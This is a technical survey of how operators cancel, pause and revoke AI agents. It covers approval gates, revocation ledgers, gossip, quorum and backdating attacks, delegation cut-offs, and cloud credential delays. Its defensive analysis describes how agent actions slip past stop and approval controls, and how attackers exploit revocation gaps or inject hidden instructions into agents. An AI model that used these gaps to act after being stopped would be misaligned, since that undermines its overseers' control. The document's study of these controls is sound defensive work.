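An asynchronous tool regularly hands control back to the framework, which can then stop it, but a tool on a separate thread keeps running. Two tools that do the same job can therefore respond differently to the same cancellation, and the operator may not know which kind is running. The versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework that Khan tested had no timeout setting for a whole run, so he imposed their deadlines from the surrounding program.

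He also tested controls that pause an agent until a person approves an action. Five of the six frameworks had one, and in all five, another action the agent had started in the same step could take effect before the person decided. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such control to test.

These tests check whether late effects can happen and don't measure how often they do. Khan ranks late effects after cancellation below approval failures because they are limited to an action already in progress. In 1,200 runs with real language models, on tasks chosen to bring out the approval problem, an action took effect during the pause 215 times. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, the models mostly made changes one at a time, and the pattern from his own tasks didn't appear in any of the 71 relevant batches. He also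 found thirteen public bug reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. One described a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a user cancelled it. The paper is a single-author preprint, but he published the versions and test programs, so the framework results should be easy to check.

Stopping an agent cleanly may be hard even for a developer who treats it as a central feature. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the software that runs an agent around its language model, and lists what should be true after a stop. Its tests confirm that no new tool starts, that the software withdraws open requests for approval, and that helper agents stop. But the software sometimes crashes on exit after a correct stop and skips its closing steps, and one test failed once in ten runs for no known reason. The tool guarantee also covers only new tools, so a tool that has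 already sent a payment request needs some check closer to the payment.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action with outside effects. Each request identifies its run. Once an operator cancels the run, the gate rejects all its later requests and discards any awaiting approval, so a leftover thread can keep running but can't change anything. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate, so Khan recommends operating-system rules that block a tool's other network connections. A tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate then fails visibly.

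The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a similar approach within each tool. The tool first prepares an action, for example by drafting an email, and then, just before sending it, checks that it still has permission. If someone has cancelled the run in the meantime, the tool discards the draft. Developers have to separate these steps in every tool, and some outside services offer no way to prepare an action without carrying it out.

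### Ending authority at its root

A gate at the manufacturer can stop P's own tools, but it can't stop a message that has already reached another company. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for that case. It is meant to establish that a given source of authority can't cause any new effect anywhere in a stated set of systems, even if some of them are still doing other work.

The protocol begins with a ledger that gives each grant of authority a version number. Suppose P acts under version 7 of the manufacturer's copper budget. At 10:40 the manufacturer records in the ledger that version 7 has ended. From then on, the issuer refuses to grant, extend or pass on any permission under version 7. The same entry fixes the list of systems that must respond and the list of messages in transit. The entry doesn't stop the ordering program, which already has P's message.

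The next step is to find the work that depends on version 7. Each task has to record which authority it uses and whether another would be enough. If the plant manager had separately authorised the same ten tonnes, the task could switch to that authority, provided it is still valid and the switch doesn't expand the task. If the order needed both P's authority and the plant manager's, it couldn't continue with only one. Other departments' orders never depended on version 7, so the ordering program keeps processing them.

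Each system that can carry out an action then installs a barrier, a permanent entry in its own log after which it refuses anything under version 7. If the metals supplier's ordering service installs its barrier at 10:42 and the confirmation arrives at 10:45, the service refuses the confirmation. If the barrier goes in at 10:47 instead, the purchase stands, and the service issues a signed receipt showing that it accepted the order before the barrier. The sequence of entries in the supplier's log determines whether the purchase stands, so nobody has to compare the two companies' clocks.

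Messages in transit need separate treatment because two reports can each be accurate when made and still miss one. The manufacturer's system might report that it has nothing left to send and then send a message, while the supplier's system reports that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique number. For each number on the list from the first step, someone must show that the receiver accepted the message, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

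Finally, a verifier combines the signed reports. It declares the authority closed only if the reports cover every system and every message. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds work that can still take effect and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer does not turn either result into a success.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all had the outcome they had registered in advance. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same action. In each of these cases, a separate process scheduled the action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted it anyway.

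| What the operator did | Cases | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled it and ended the authority at the root | 1 | Accepted |
| Did both and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

Because only the intervention changed, the comparison shows that the barrier stopped the action. The system also refused the late action in two further tests, one after a restart and one in which a process had an outdated copy of the ledger. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

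The tests ran locally, without network requests, real credentials or outside services, and an "action" was only an entry in a record. Labels such as MCP and A2A described the kind of system a case represented, but the tests didn't use either protocol. The results show that the program follows its own rules, but not whether a metals supplier would install a barrier at a customer's request or could do so quickly. The proof that the method works in general also assumes that the list of systems is complete, which will be hard to guarantee for agents that find new partners by themselves.

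### When an endpoint gives no evidence

Suppose the metals supplier's service accepts orders by email and provides no way to check their status. It can't install a barrier or send a receipt, and its orders don't expire. If the manufacturer sends a cancellation and gets no reply, the supplier may have deleted the order, or a clerk may still process it on Monday. The manufacturer can't tell which from anything it can observe.

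Zhu and Wang prove more generally that if a system gives neither a complete list of its outstanding work nor a barrier it can enforce, no method based on the remaining evidence can always reach the right answer. Both "closed" and "still open" will sometimes be wrong, so the verifier has to return "indeterminate", even if every other system has reported perfectly. A supplier that goes offline permanently can leave the answer undetermined forever.

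In a decentralised network, each company chooses what to reveal about its own systems, so a manufacturer that revokes a compromised agent will probably often be unable to find out what a supplier's system will do with an order the agent has already placed. The manufacturer can still telephone the supplier, instruct its bank to hold the payment, or refuse the delivery. These steps may contain the harm, even though they don't establish what the supplier's system will do. The manufacturer can also prepare by letting agents place large orders only with suppliers that offer a status query, or whose orders lapse unless someone confirms them.

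### What revocation can't undo

Revocation can't take back information that A has already read. The manufacturer can't replace a customer's date of birth or a secret negotiating position, but it can and should replace any password or API key that A has read, even if nobody has used it yet, because an attacker could come back with that credential under a different name.

Revocation also doesn't undo actions the agent has already completed. A delivered email stays delivered, and a captured payment stands until someone refunds it. Zhu and Wang state that their protocol does not certify the reversal of earlier effects, and they treat compensation as a separate task that needs its own authorisation. P can no longer cancel the copper order because the manufacturer has withdrawn its access to the supplier, so another agent or a person needs permission to cancel it. A company that arranges this permission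 only after an incident may miss the supplier's cancellation deadline.

False information can also spread through honest systems. If B used A's prices between 10:15 and 10:40 to calculate an average, set a budget and advise agent C, cutting off A doesn't correct any of those results. B's operator has to find everything B based on A's messages during that time, which is practical only if B recorded where each price came from.

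## Telling other agents, and who may revoke

Suppose 12 agents trust agent A, and the operator of one of them, B, deletes A's key. The other 11 still accept everything A sends, including any false prices. Pilot Protocol's fleet script removes many peers from one agent, not one peer from many agents, so all 12 operators have to delete A's key to cut it off completely, and 11 of them don't yet know that anything is wrong.

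B's operator may not know who the other 11 are. Pilot Protocol lets an agent see only the peers it has been introduced to, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't map the rest of the network. The same rule stops B from finding A's other customers. A has a list, but an attacker controls A. The supplier might recover the list from a backup, and Pilot's registry could derive it from its record of trust pairs. B's operator therefore has to go through the supplier or the registry, or warn the whole network.

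### Telling the revoked agent

Pilot also tries to notify A, the revoked agent. Its developers say this lets A clean up its own state and stop trying to reconnect. If A is honest, the notice is useful because A can stop resending prices and alert its owner, who may be unaware of the fault.

If an attacker controls A, they learn from the notice that B's operator has detected the compromise. They can then use the remaining time to exploit the other 11 peers, erase logs or prepare a new identity.

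The usual reply, that failed packets would reveal the cut anyway, is mostly right. A Pilot agent that is sending data gives up after about 43 seconds on a fast connection, and an attacker who watches for acknowledgements would become suspicious sooner. But failed packets could also mean that B has crashed, and a notice would remove that doubt. Sending no notice therefore keeps the attacker unsure for perhaps a minute longer, which is of little use unless someone spends that time warning the other peers.

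A receiver can also refuse openly and give a reason. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* describes an identity system for agents in which each receiver sits behind a gateway. The gateway replies with error code 401 if the caller's identity is invalid, expired or revoked, and with 403 if the identity is valid but the two agents have no confirmed trust pair. An honest owner who sees a 403 knows to contact the receiver's operator, while one who sees a 401 knows to check the agent's own credentials. But a 403 also suggests to an attacker that only this gateway has refused A and that the others are still worth attacking.

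B could instead acknowledge A's prices and discard them. This hides the cut-off for longer, but it keeps a tunnel open to a hostile agent, and an honest supplier would keep sending data that nobody reads.

When B's operator suspects an attack, the best order is probably to cut A off, telephone the supplier, warn the other peers, and notify A last. If the evidence points to an ordinary fault, B can notify A immediately, since there is no attacker to tip off.

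### Revocation lists and broadcasts

A revocation list is a signed list of the agents or credentials that receivers should refuse. In Clawdentity, the registry adds a revoked agent to the list and signs it again, and each gateway downloads a fresh copy every 300 seconds by default. A gateway that refreshed just before the revocation keeps accepting A for almost five minutes, enough time for about 3,000 actions at 10 a second. A five-minute token has the same maximum delay, but one revocation list covers every agent.

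If A's 12 peers refresh at unrelated times, the average gateway learns of the revocation after 150 seconds. The last of the 12 learns after about

300 × 12/13 = 277 seconds

With more gateways, the last one to refuse A takes closer to the full 300 seconds, so an operator who needs all of them to refuse A should plan for the whole interval.

Each gateway's operator also chooses whether the gateway fails open or closed when the list is out of date. The risks are the same as when a receiver can't reach an issuer.

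A central broadcast avoids the wait for the next download. The registry sends the notice directly to every receiver, much as an issuer pushes events to the services that rely on it. In a network of 1,000 agents, that takes 999 messages, which can all arrive within a second or so. The registry must be running and reachable, and must have an up-to-date address for each agent.

Publishing a revocation quickly doesn't help if the receiver has stopped checking for it. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index through which agents find each other, and claims that it allows revocation in under a second. The design combines credentials that last less than five minutes with a published list of credential statuses. The short lifetime alone would allow almost five minutes of misuse, so revocation in under a second depends on receivers checking the list. But in the same design,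 two agents that have completed their first handshake don't need the index again until their session expires. If B set up an hour-long session with A at 10:30 and the registry published A's revocation at 10:40, B could keep accepting prices from A until 11:30 unless it also checked the status list during the session.

### Gossip

Gossip works without a central sender. Each agent that hears the notice passes it on to a few others, and they do the same.

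Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, and every second each agent that knows about A's revocation tells three others at random. Some of those agents will already know. On average, the number who know one second later is

next = now + (1,000 − now) × (1 − e^(−3 × now / 999))

| Seconds after the first agent knows | Agents that know |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 4 | 221 |
| 5 | 598 |
| 6 | 933 |
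| 7 | 996 |
| 8 | 999.8 on average, and all 1,000 in about four runs out of five |

This takes about 8,500 messages, compared with 999 for a broadcast, because in the last few seconds most agents are telling others what they already know. A revocation notice is small, so the extra traffic is acceptable. Even if an attacker controlled 100 of the 1,000 agents and none of them passed the notice on, this would delay it by less than a second.

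Repeating the revocation notice matters more. If each agent tells three others once and then stops, about 60 of the 1,000 never hear of the revocation. If each tells five, about seven never hear of it. Deochake's simulation of heartbeats showed the same weakness.

The calculation also assumes that every agent can contact every other agent. In a network like Pilot, where an agent knows only its peers, agents can pass the notice only along existing trust pairs. If A's 12 customers are connected to each other only through A, gossip from one can't reach the other 11, because the attacker won't forward a notice of A's revocation.

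### Agents that were offline

An agent that was switched off during those eight seconds still trusts A when it comes back. It should fetch the notices it missed before it accepts anything, so a registry or some of its peers must keep them. They can delete a notice about a token once the token expires, but they must keep a notice about an identity key indefinitely because the key has no expiry date.

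Researchers have studied this problem most closely for local-first software, which stores shared data on users' own devices and synchronises it without a central server. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which every device keeps a linked history of permissions, revocations and edits. Each new entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entries its author had already seen, so a device that receives an entry without its predecessors can detect the gap and wait for them. Ordinary gossip doesn't reveal such gaps. A device that receives no later entries, though, still can't tell that it has missed a revocation. *GUARDTs* has to assume that honest devices can eventually reach each other.

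Their main example involves a travel plan for engineers who inspect industrial plants. Alice owns the plan and lets Bob edit the inspection notes, and Bob lets Eve edit the note about one valve. When a thief steals Eve's tablet, Alice revokes Eve's access. Every device keeps the edit from Eve that Alice had already received, but drops a second edit that was still on its way when Alice revoked access. The devices use the linked history to decide which edits to keep, without comparing clocks.

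A device that hasn't heard about the revocation applies the second edit, then removes it when the notice arrives. This works well for notes about a valve but not for a copper order, because B can't undo the purchase. An agent that takes irreversible actions should check for missed revocations before each large one, even if that means waiting.

The rule can also discard honest users' work. If Eve wrote the second edit herself before the theft, she loses it. Reading is restricted less strictly than writing. If a colleague who hasn't heard about the theft adds a note about the valve, other devices may still send it to the stolen tablet.

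### Who may order a revocation

The main candidates to revoke trust in an agent are its owner, a single peer, a registry and a quorum, which is a minimum number of agents that have to agree.

| Who decides | Who has to obey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A's owner | Every receiver that accepts the owner's notice or the registry's list | The owner may be asleep, unaware or unwilling |
| One peer | Only that peer | Everyone else still accepts A |
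| A registry | Every receiver that reads its list | A mistake or a break-in at the registry can cut off anyone |
| A quorum of peers | Every member that agreed to the rule | Slow, and open to fake identities |

Clawdentity combines the first three. A receiver's operator can remove A's trust pair from their own gateway, which blocks A there immediately but leaves it valid elsewhere. Only A's owner or an administrator can revoke A at the registry, and each gateway applies the revocation when it next refreshes its list. The manufacturer therefore cannot revoke the supplier's agent for everyone. Clawdentity recommends that the receiver first block A to contain the damage, and that the owner or an administrator then revoke it globally.

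This division seems right for most networks. B's operator can stop listening to a supplier without anyone's permission, but can't disconnect it from its other customers. The weak point is the handover between the two companies. If the supplier's staff don't answer the phone for three hours, the other 11 customers stay exposed during that time. Companies that connect their agents should exchange emergency contacts beforehand and agree when a registry administrator may act without the owner.

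In the local-first design, whoever granted a permission may revoke it, and so may anyone further up the chain of delegation. Alice could therefore revoke Eve's access without waiting for Bob, but Bob could never revoke Alice's. Kuessner and colleagues also make it impossible to revoke the first user, from whom all permissions come, so nobody could remove an attacker who took over that user. A company that uses such a design shouldn't give the first user's key to an agent that reads web pages and email, and would be safer keeping it offline.

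A quorum prevents a company from deciding alone. Suppose seven of A's 12 peers must agree before all 12 cut it off. An attacker who controls six of them can block any revocation by refusing to vote, and one who controls seven can remove any honest agent.

Those numbers mean little if one party can create as many identities as it likes. In *ERA*, Dougal (2026) warns that a group administrator can create fake administrators and win any vote. A network could give each company one vote, but somebody would have to check which companies are real and which agents belong to them. There may also be few independent voters, and three votes from one company's agents offer little more protection than one. Dougal works for Element, which builds software on Matrix, a messaging protocol that connects servers run by different organisations. He examined 213,490 Matrix chat rooms with at least three privileged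 users and found that most administrators in a room shared a single domain.

### False revocation

The faster a network spreads revocations, the more damage a false one can do before anyone checks it. Suppose a rival of the supplier takes over one purchasing agent and announces that A is compromised. If every agent obeys any peer's notice, the gossip in the table above would disconnect an honest supplier from the whole network in about eight seconds. Each of its 12 customers would then have to approve it again.

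The obvious protection is to require a signature from someone with the authority to revoke, such as A's owner or the registry. Attackers will then try to steal that authority. A thief who copies A's private key can sign a "suicide note" of the kind Rivest proposed, but this only ends the identity the thief has stolen. Theft of the supplier's registry login is more dangerous because it could let the thief revoke all of the supplier's agents at once, so that login needs stronger protection than the agents' own keys.

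A warning from a peer can still be useful if receivers treat it as a reason for caution. After a warning about A, each customer might refuse orders above $500 for an hour while someone telephones the supplier. The limit expires if nobody confirms the warning. A false warning would block large orders at 12 companies for an hour, but nobody would have to rebuild connections. Receivers should count only warnings from peers they have already approved, so that an attacker can't keep sending them under new names.

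Receivers can check some accusations themselves. If A signs two different prices for the same order number, anyone who has both messages can verify that A contradicted itself. The contradiction doesn't prove an attack, but it is reason enough to suspend a supplier's agent. Most accusations are harder to check. A false copper price, for example, can have a valid signature, so the receiver has to know the copper market to judge it.

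The wording of a notice can also do harm. Clawdentity's revocation list allows a written reason of up to 280 characters for each entry, and every gateway that downloads the list can read it. If someone writes "suspected fraud" about an honest supplier, its customers may remember this long after the registry corrects the entry. Agents driven by language models add another danger, because an attacker might simply tell B that A is compromised. The software that manages B's keys should therefore accept only signed notices in a fixed format.

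### When two agents revoke each other

If A and B delete each other's keys at the same moment, there is no conflict, because both deletions end the connection. Conflict arises when they share a group in which each can remove the other.

Suppose agent S, run by the supplier, and agent M, run by the manufacturer, are both administrators of a network for copper traders. S and M remove each other at the same time. Some members receive S's order first and others receive M's first. The members need to agree on who is still an administrator, and an attacker may control either S or M. When the research lab Ink & Switch began work on Keyhive, its access-control project for local-first software, it listed this among the tricky cases it had to solve (*Welcome to the Keyhive*).

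An attacker can also create the conflict deliberately. Each order lists the earlier orders its sender had seen. Suppose M removes a compromised S, and S receives the order. S then removes M but omits M's order from the list. Dougal calls this backdating. The resulting records look the same as if the two orders had crossed in the network by chance, so members cannot tell from the records whether S had seen M's order.

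He goes through the possible rules and finds a way for an attacker to exploit each one.

| Rule for two conflicting removals | How a compromised administrator exploits it |
|---|---|
| Both take effect | It backdates a removal and takes the honest administrator down with it |
| Neither takes effect | It backdates a removal to cancel its own |
| The more senior administrator wins | If it is the senior one, it backdates a removal and nobody can ever remove it |
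| The earlier timestamp or lower fingerprint wins | It alters trivial details of its order until that order comes first |
| A majority of administrators decides | It adds fake administrators and backdates their appointment |
| The administrator with more computing power wins | It uses a more powerful computer |

Permanently banning anyone who backdates is not a complete remedy, because some backdating can't be detected. Dougal adds that honest users sometimes backdate by accident, for instance when they restore a phone from a backup that lacks their latest messages.

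He proposes a neutral arbiter that both administrators trust. The arbiter periodically signs a statement of the latest orders it has received. Members apply everything covered by the first statement before anything covered by the second. If the first statement covers M's removal of S, a backdated order from S can only fall under a later statement. By then S is no longer an administrator, so the order has no effect. Members can keep working if the arbiter is offline, but recent removals stay open to dispute until it returns.

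S can still retaliate if it answers before the arbiter signs, so the arbiter should sign soon after every removal instead of waiting for a large batch. The arbiter could cheat by signing two conflicting statements, but anyone with both could prove it.

The arbiter decides which order came first, and that may favour the attacker. If a compromised S removes M before anyone suspects it, the arbiter will correctly record that S acted first, and the group will need someone above both administrators to restore M. Matrix recently gave room creators a permanent role that nobody, not even another creator, can remove. Creators can therefore no longer race to remove each other, but members can get away from a compromised creator only by moving to a new room.

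### Putting the order on a ledger

A ledger is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, so it can order revocations without a single arbiter. The drawback is the wait for finality, the point after which nobody can reorder or remove an entry. Until then, an action and the revocation meant to stop it are both pending, and either may come first.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by delaying large actions. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent that may trade up to $50,000. The ledger adds a block of entries every 12 seconds and takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to make an entry final. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, or nearly 13 minutes.

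Suppose the agent submits a $50,000 trade at block 0. Alice suspects tampering and submits a revocation of the agent's authority at block 5, which becomes final at block 25. At block 64 the program that controls the agent's wallet checks for a revocation, finds Alice's, and rejects the trade.

If Alice had waited until block 50, her revocation would have become final at about block 70, six blocks too late. The time she actually has is the delay minus the time to finality:

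64 − 20 = 44 blocks, or 8.8 minutes

The paper's proof treats a revocation submitted at any point in the 64 blocks as early enough, but in the paper's own example, one submitted at block 50 is not safely covered. The 44-block limit is therefore the one to use, with a margin for days when the ledger is slow.

Even 8.8 minutes gives a person little time to react. In the exposure example at the start, noticing and deciding took 25 minutes, or 125 blocks. The delay would have to exceed 145 blocks, or 29 minutes, to stop that trade. A manufacturer could easily wait half an hour before committing to a year's supply of copper, but a trading agent usually can't.

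Only trades above the threshold have to wait, so an attacker could avoid the delay by splitting the $50,000 into five trades of $10,000, unless the rule adds them together. Alice's revocation may also be visible for four minutes before it takes effect, which gives an attacker who watches the ledger enough warning to make those trades.

### How much should fall with the agent

Revoking A may also affect agents that A has authorised. Enough of them must be cut off to remove an attacker's access without stopping honest work. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes removing a single delegation and then cutting off only the agents that have no other valid route to their authority.

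Suppose a manufacturer authorises a planning agent and a budget agent. Both of them authorise the same ordering agent, which in turn authorises a delivery agent at another company:

manufacturer → planning agent → ordering agent → delivery agent

manufacturer → budget agent → ordering agent → delivery agent

The manufacturer withdraws the delegation from the planning agent to the ordering agent. To find out who loses authority, VERA follows the arrows from the manufacturer twice, once with the withdrawn delegation and once without it:

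agents cut off = agents reachable before − agents reachable after

Both lists contain all four agents because the ordering agent can still trace its authority through the budget agent, so no agent is cut off. A simpler system that removes everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the ordering and delivery agents, even though the budget agent still authorises their work.

If the budget agent had never authorised the ordering agent, withdrawing the same delegation should cut off both the ordering agent and the delivery agent. A system that checks only the manufacturer's own records would find the ordering agent but miss the delivery agent, because it belongs to another company.

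When several delegations are withdrawn together, the software has to remove them all before following the arrows. If the manufacturer withdraws both routes to the ordering agent and the software considers each one separately, it finds each time that the other route still works, and cuts off nobody. The researchers tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, and considering the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. An operator is most likely to meet this problem during an incident, when revoking many delegations in a hurry.

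A receiver at another company can check which agents keep their authority without asking a central service. It gets a signed route for each of those agents, and a signed list of all the delegations each excluded agent had accepted. The lists stop anyone from hiding a delegation that would have let an excluded agent keep its authority. In a network of 2,000 agents, finding the agents to exclude took about 2 milliseconds, and checking this proof took about half a second.

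The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with 25 combinations of workflow and input. An agent had more than one source of authority in 13 of them. The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Correct results | Agents with another source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | Kept in all 320 selected cases |
| Remove everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Removed in all 320 |
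| Look only at one company's agents | 49.0% | Not reported; missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed companies |

VERA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its own formula defines the correct answer. The other two rows are more informative, because they show how often the simpler methods depart from that formula. The researchers used their own workflows and ran each combination 20 times, so the 1,960 withdrawals are far from independent. They also examined 18 networks from other developers' LangGraph applications. Eight had an agent with several sources of authority, and removing everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the delegations.

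The formula applies only when one valid source of authority is enough. If the manufacturer requires both the planning agent and the budget agent to approve an order, losing either approval should stop the order, so the software needs a different rule.

VERA alone is not enough when an agent is compromised. Suppose an attacker controlled the planning agent for an hour and sent the ordering agent hidden instructions. The ordering agent still has valid authority from the budget agent, so VERA keeps it running, possibly under the attacker's influence. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that in some cases, such as a stolen key, revoking the whole agent is better than removing one delegation. In an attack, the operator could suspend every agent that received messages from the planning agent, examine them, and use VERA's list to decide which ones to restore. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver notice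 of a withdrawal, so a receiver that hasn't been notified will keep accepting every agent on the list.

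## Where the time goes: measured delays and late detection

Each receiver still has to change what it accepts, no matter how it learns of a revocation. Liu and colleagues studied this last step in the experiment mentioned near the start, in which four of eight gateways kept accepting calls after a revocation. They wanted to know when an operator can safely call a revocation complete.

### A revocation that never reached four gateways

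The experiment ran on 16 machines rented in one Amazon cloud region. Eight ran gateways, which decided whether to let an agent's tool calls through. Two ran receivers, which took in revocation notices and passed each one on to four gateways. The other six ran the issuer (an open-source identity server called Keycloak), the issuer's database, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the tool calls, and a program that caused the fault.

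In each test, the researchers logged out a session at the issuer, which sent a signed notice to both receivers. They then sent 225 calls to create a file or add a database row, all relying on the revoked session. They counted the files and rows directly, because a gateway's record of a refusal wouldn't prove that the call had no effect.

A firewall rule on one receiver created the fault by blocking only its messages to the gateways. That receiver could still get notices from the issuer, and its gateways could still receive calls and reach the file and database services. The table shows one notice's progress through the six stages.

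| Stage | What has happened | Normal delivery | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes | Yes |
| Queued | The sender has saved a signed notice for delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Transport acknowledged | The receiver has replied that it has the notice | Yes | Yes |
| Persisted | The receiver has verified the notice and saved it | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway enforced | Every gateway has saved the refusal and returned a receipt | Yes | No, four receipts are missing |
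| Effect prevented | No forbidden file or row appears during a stated period | Yes, none of 225 calls took effect | No, 112 of 225 calls took effect |

The researchers ran this 30 times, alternating which condition came first. After each fault, they removed the firewall rule, waited for the four missing receipts and sent the 225 calls again. None of these calls took effect, so the gateways still worked, and the fault alone explains why they had accepted the calls earlier. They then built a second set of 16 machines, repeated everything and got the same counts.

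The counts match so exactly because they follow from the layout. The 225 calls went to the eight gateways in rotation, so one gateway got 29 calls and the other seven got 28 each. The blocked receiver served four of the gateways with 28:

4 × 28 / 225 = 112 / 225 = 49.78%

If it had served only one of them, the result would have been 28 out of 225, or 12.4%. The researchers knew the figure before they ran the test, so it isn't a failure rate, and the repetitions show only that the software behaves consistently. The experiment doesn't measure a delay either, because the fault lasted until the researchers removed it. In a real network, the four gateways would have kept accepting calls until someone repaired the link or the credential expired.

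### What delivery records can prove

Liu and colleagues also argue that no program could detect this failure from delivery records alone. Two revocations can have identical records up to the point where the receiver saves the notice, but different outcomes. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent's calls. In the other, one gateway never gets the notice and accepts a call. A program that reads only those records must give the same answer for both, so whether it answers "complete" or "incomplete", it will be wrong about one of them.

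When gateways keep accepting an agent's calls until they receive a revocation, the operator needs a receipt from each one to know that the revocation has taken effect and, ideally, a separate check on what the agent actually changed. If every gateway instead refused calls after 30 seconds without fresh confirmation, the operator could wait 30 seconds and know that the revocation had taken effect.

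Resending the notice is also difficult. Once a receiver acknowledges a notice, Keycloak counts it as delivered, so the receiver can't get it again by asking for pending notices. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipts. The researchers simulated one such repair route in a network of 1,000 gateways, with an operator suppressing notices to 20% of them. Each gateway wrongly accepted fewer than one call on average, compared with about 51 when gateways regularly polled a log of revocations. The repair route used eight messages per gateway, two more than polling. When the operator suppressed 50% of the notices, the repair route needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which the researchers reported as a failure because it exceeded a limit they had set in advance.

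They also wrote a monitoring program that marks a revocation complete only if every listed gateway has returned a receipt and no forbidden effect has occurred by the end of a stated period. They tried it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation, and it classified all eight correctly. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the notice was saved wrongly passed the other seven, and a rule that relied on gateway receipts wrongly passed five. The researchers chose these cases to expose such mistakes, so the counts aren't error rates. The program can't cover unlisted gateways.

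### The same fault with a live agent

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, but a real agent may change its plans when a gateway refuses a call. The researchers therefore also tested an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for models that use tools. It ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They gave it ten tasks, twice in each condition, and revoked its session just after its first tool call.

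| | Normal delivery | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Calls after the revocation | 31 | 344 |
| Calls the gateways allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two further calls per run when the gateways refused them and about 19 when they didn't, so the two columns don't compare the same calls with and without enforcement. An attacker would have less reason than this agent to give up after two refusals. The agent also performed poorly, passing the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, although 20 of the 60 involved no revocation. A more capable agent might do more damage with the same number of calls.

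### Delays at cloud providers

Revocation notices often arrive late even when nothing is broken. Many agents get their credentials from large cloud providers, which keep copies of their access records on many machines and update them gradually. As a result, some servers still accept a credential after others have begun to refuse it.

The next table gives the providers' own figures, taken from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, Microsoft's documentation of its Entra identity service, and two AWS pages, *Troubleshoot IAM* and *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. IAM is AWS's system for managing access. KMS manages encryption keys, so its delay is only loosely comparable with the others.

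| Provider | Change | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Edit an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud | Change who belongs to a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Microsoft Entra | Disable a user or revoke a user's sessions | Up to 15 minutes at services that receive revocation events |
| Microsoft Entra | Change an access policy or a group | Up to a day, or two hours in some cases |
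| AWS IAM | Change access | No figure |
| AWS KMS | Any change | Usually under a few seconds, sometimes several minutes |

Only Microsoft gives maximum times. Google adds "or longer" to its delays, so they have no stated upper limit. AWS advises customers to check that a change has spread before they depend on it.

How quickly an agent loses access can depend more on the command used than on the provider. Removing an agent from a group can take hours to take effect at Google and a day at Microsoft. Google Cloud says that removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. When a group change has to apply immediately, Microsoft tells administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

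Independent testers have timed some of these systems, though not always the same changes. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials for the security company Aikido. In each trial, Leon deleted a Google API key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (Insinuator, 2026), a blog post from the security company ERNW, reports tests of Microsoft user accounts. The testers triggered each revocation event three times at each of four services and tried the token every ten seconds.

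| Credential | Measured time until it stopped working |
|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16 |
| Newer Google API key for Gemini models | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Microsoft user's token at SharePoint or Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft user's token at Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft user's token at Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |

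The earlier example of an exposure window allowed 15 seconds for recording, delivering and enforcing a revocation. A deleted Google API key took a median of about 960 seconds to stop working. An agent that takes 10 actions a second could attempt 9,600 actions in that time, although some would fail because the servers stopped accepting the key at different moments. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An attacker can retry a refused request, so a single refusal doesn't show that the key has stopped working. Leon recommends treating the deletion of such a key as a process that takes 30 minutes.

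When a user deletes a key, Google tells them it can no longer make requests, which these results contradict. Google first declined to change anything, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 and classed the delay as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

Much shorter delays can still be dangerous. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's finding that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, during which an attacker could use them to create new credentials. The attacker needs only one action to do this, and at 10 actions a second could take about 40 before the keys stop working.

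The Entra measurements fall within Microsoft's stated 15 minutes, but three attempts per case are too few to establish a maximum. They also apply only to services that process revocation events. ERNW's testers checked 740 Microsoft services and found signs of support in 33. Elsewhere, a token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. Even at a service with support, the program requesting a token specifies whether it will respond to revocation events. A thief with a stolen refresh token can therefore request one that doesn't, unless the company has tied refresh tokens to particular devices.

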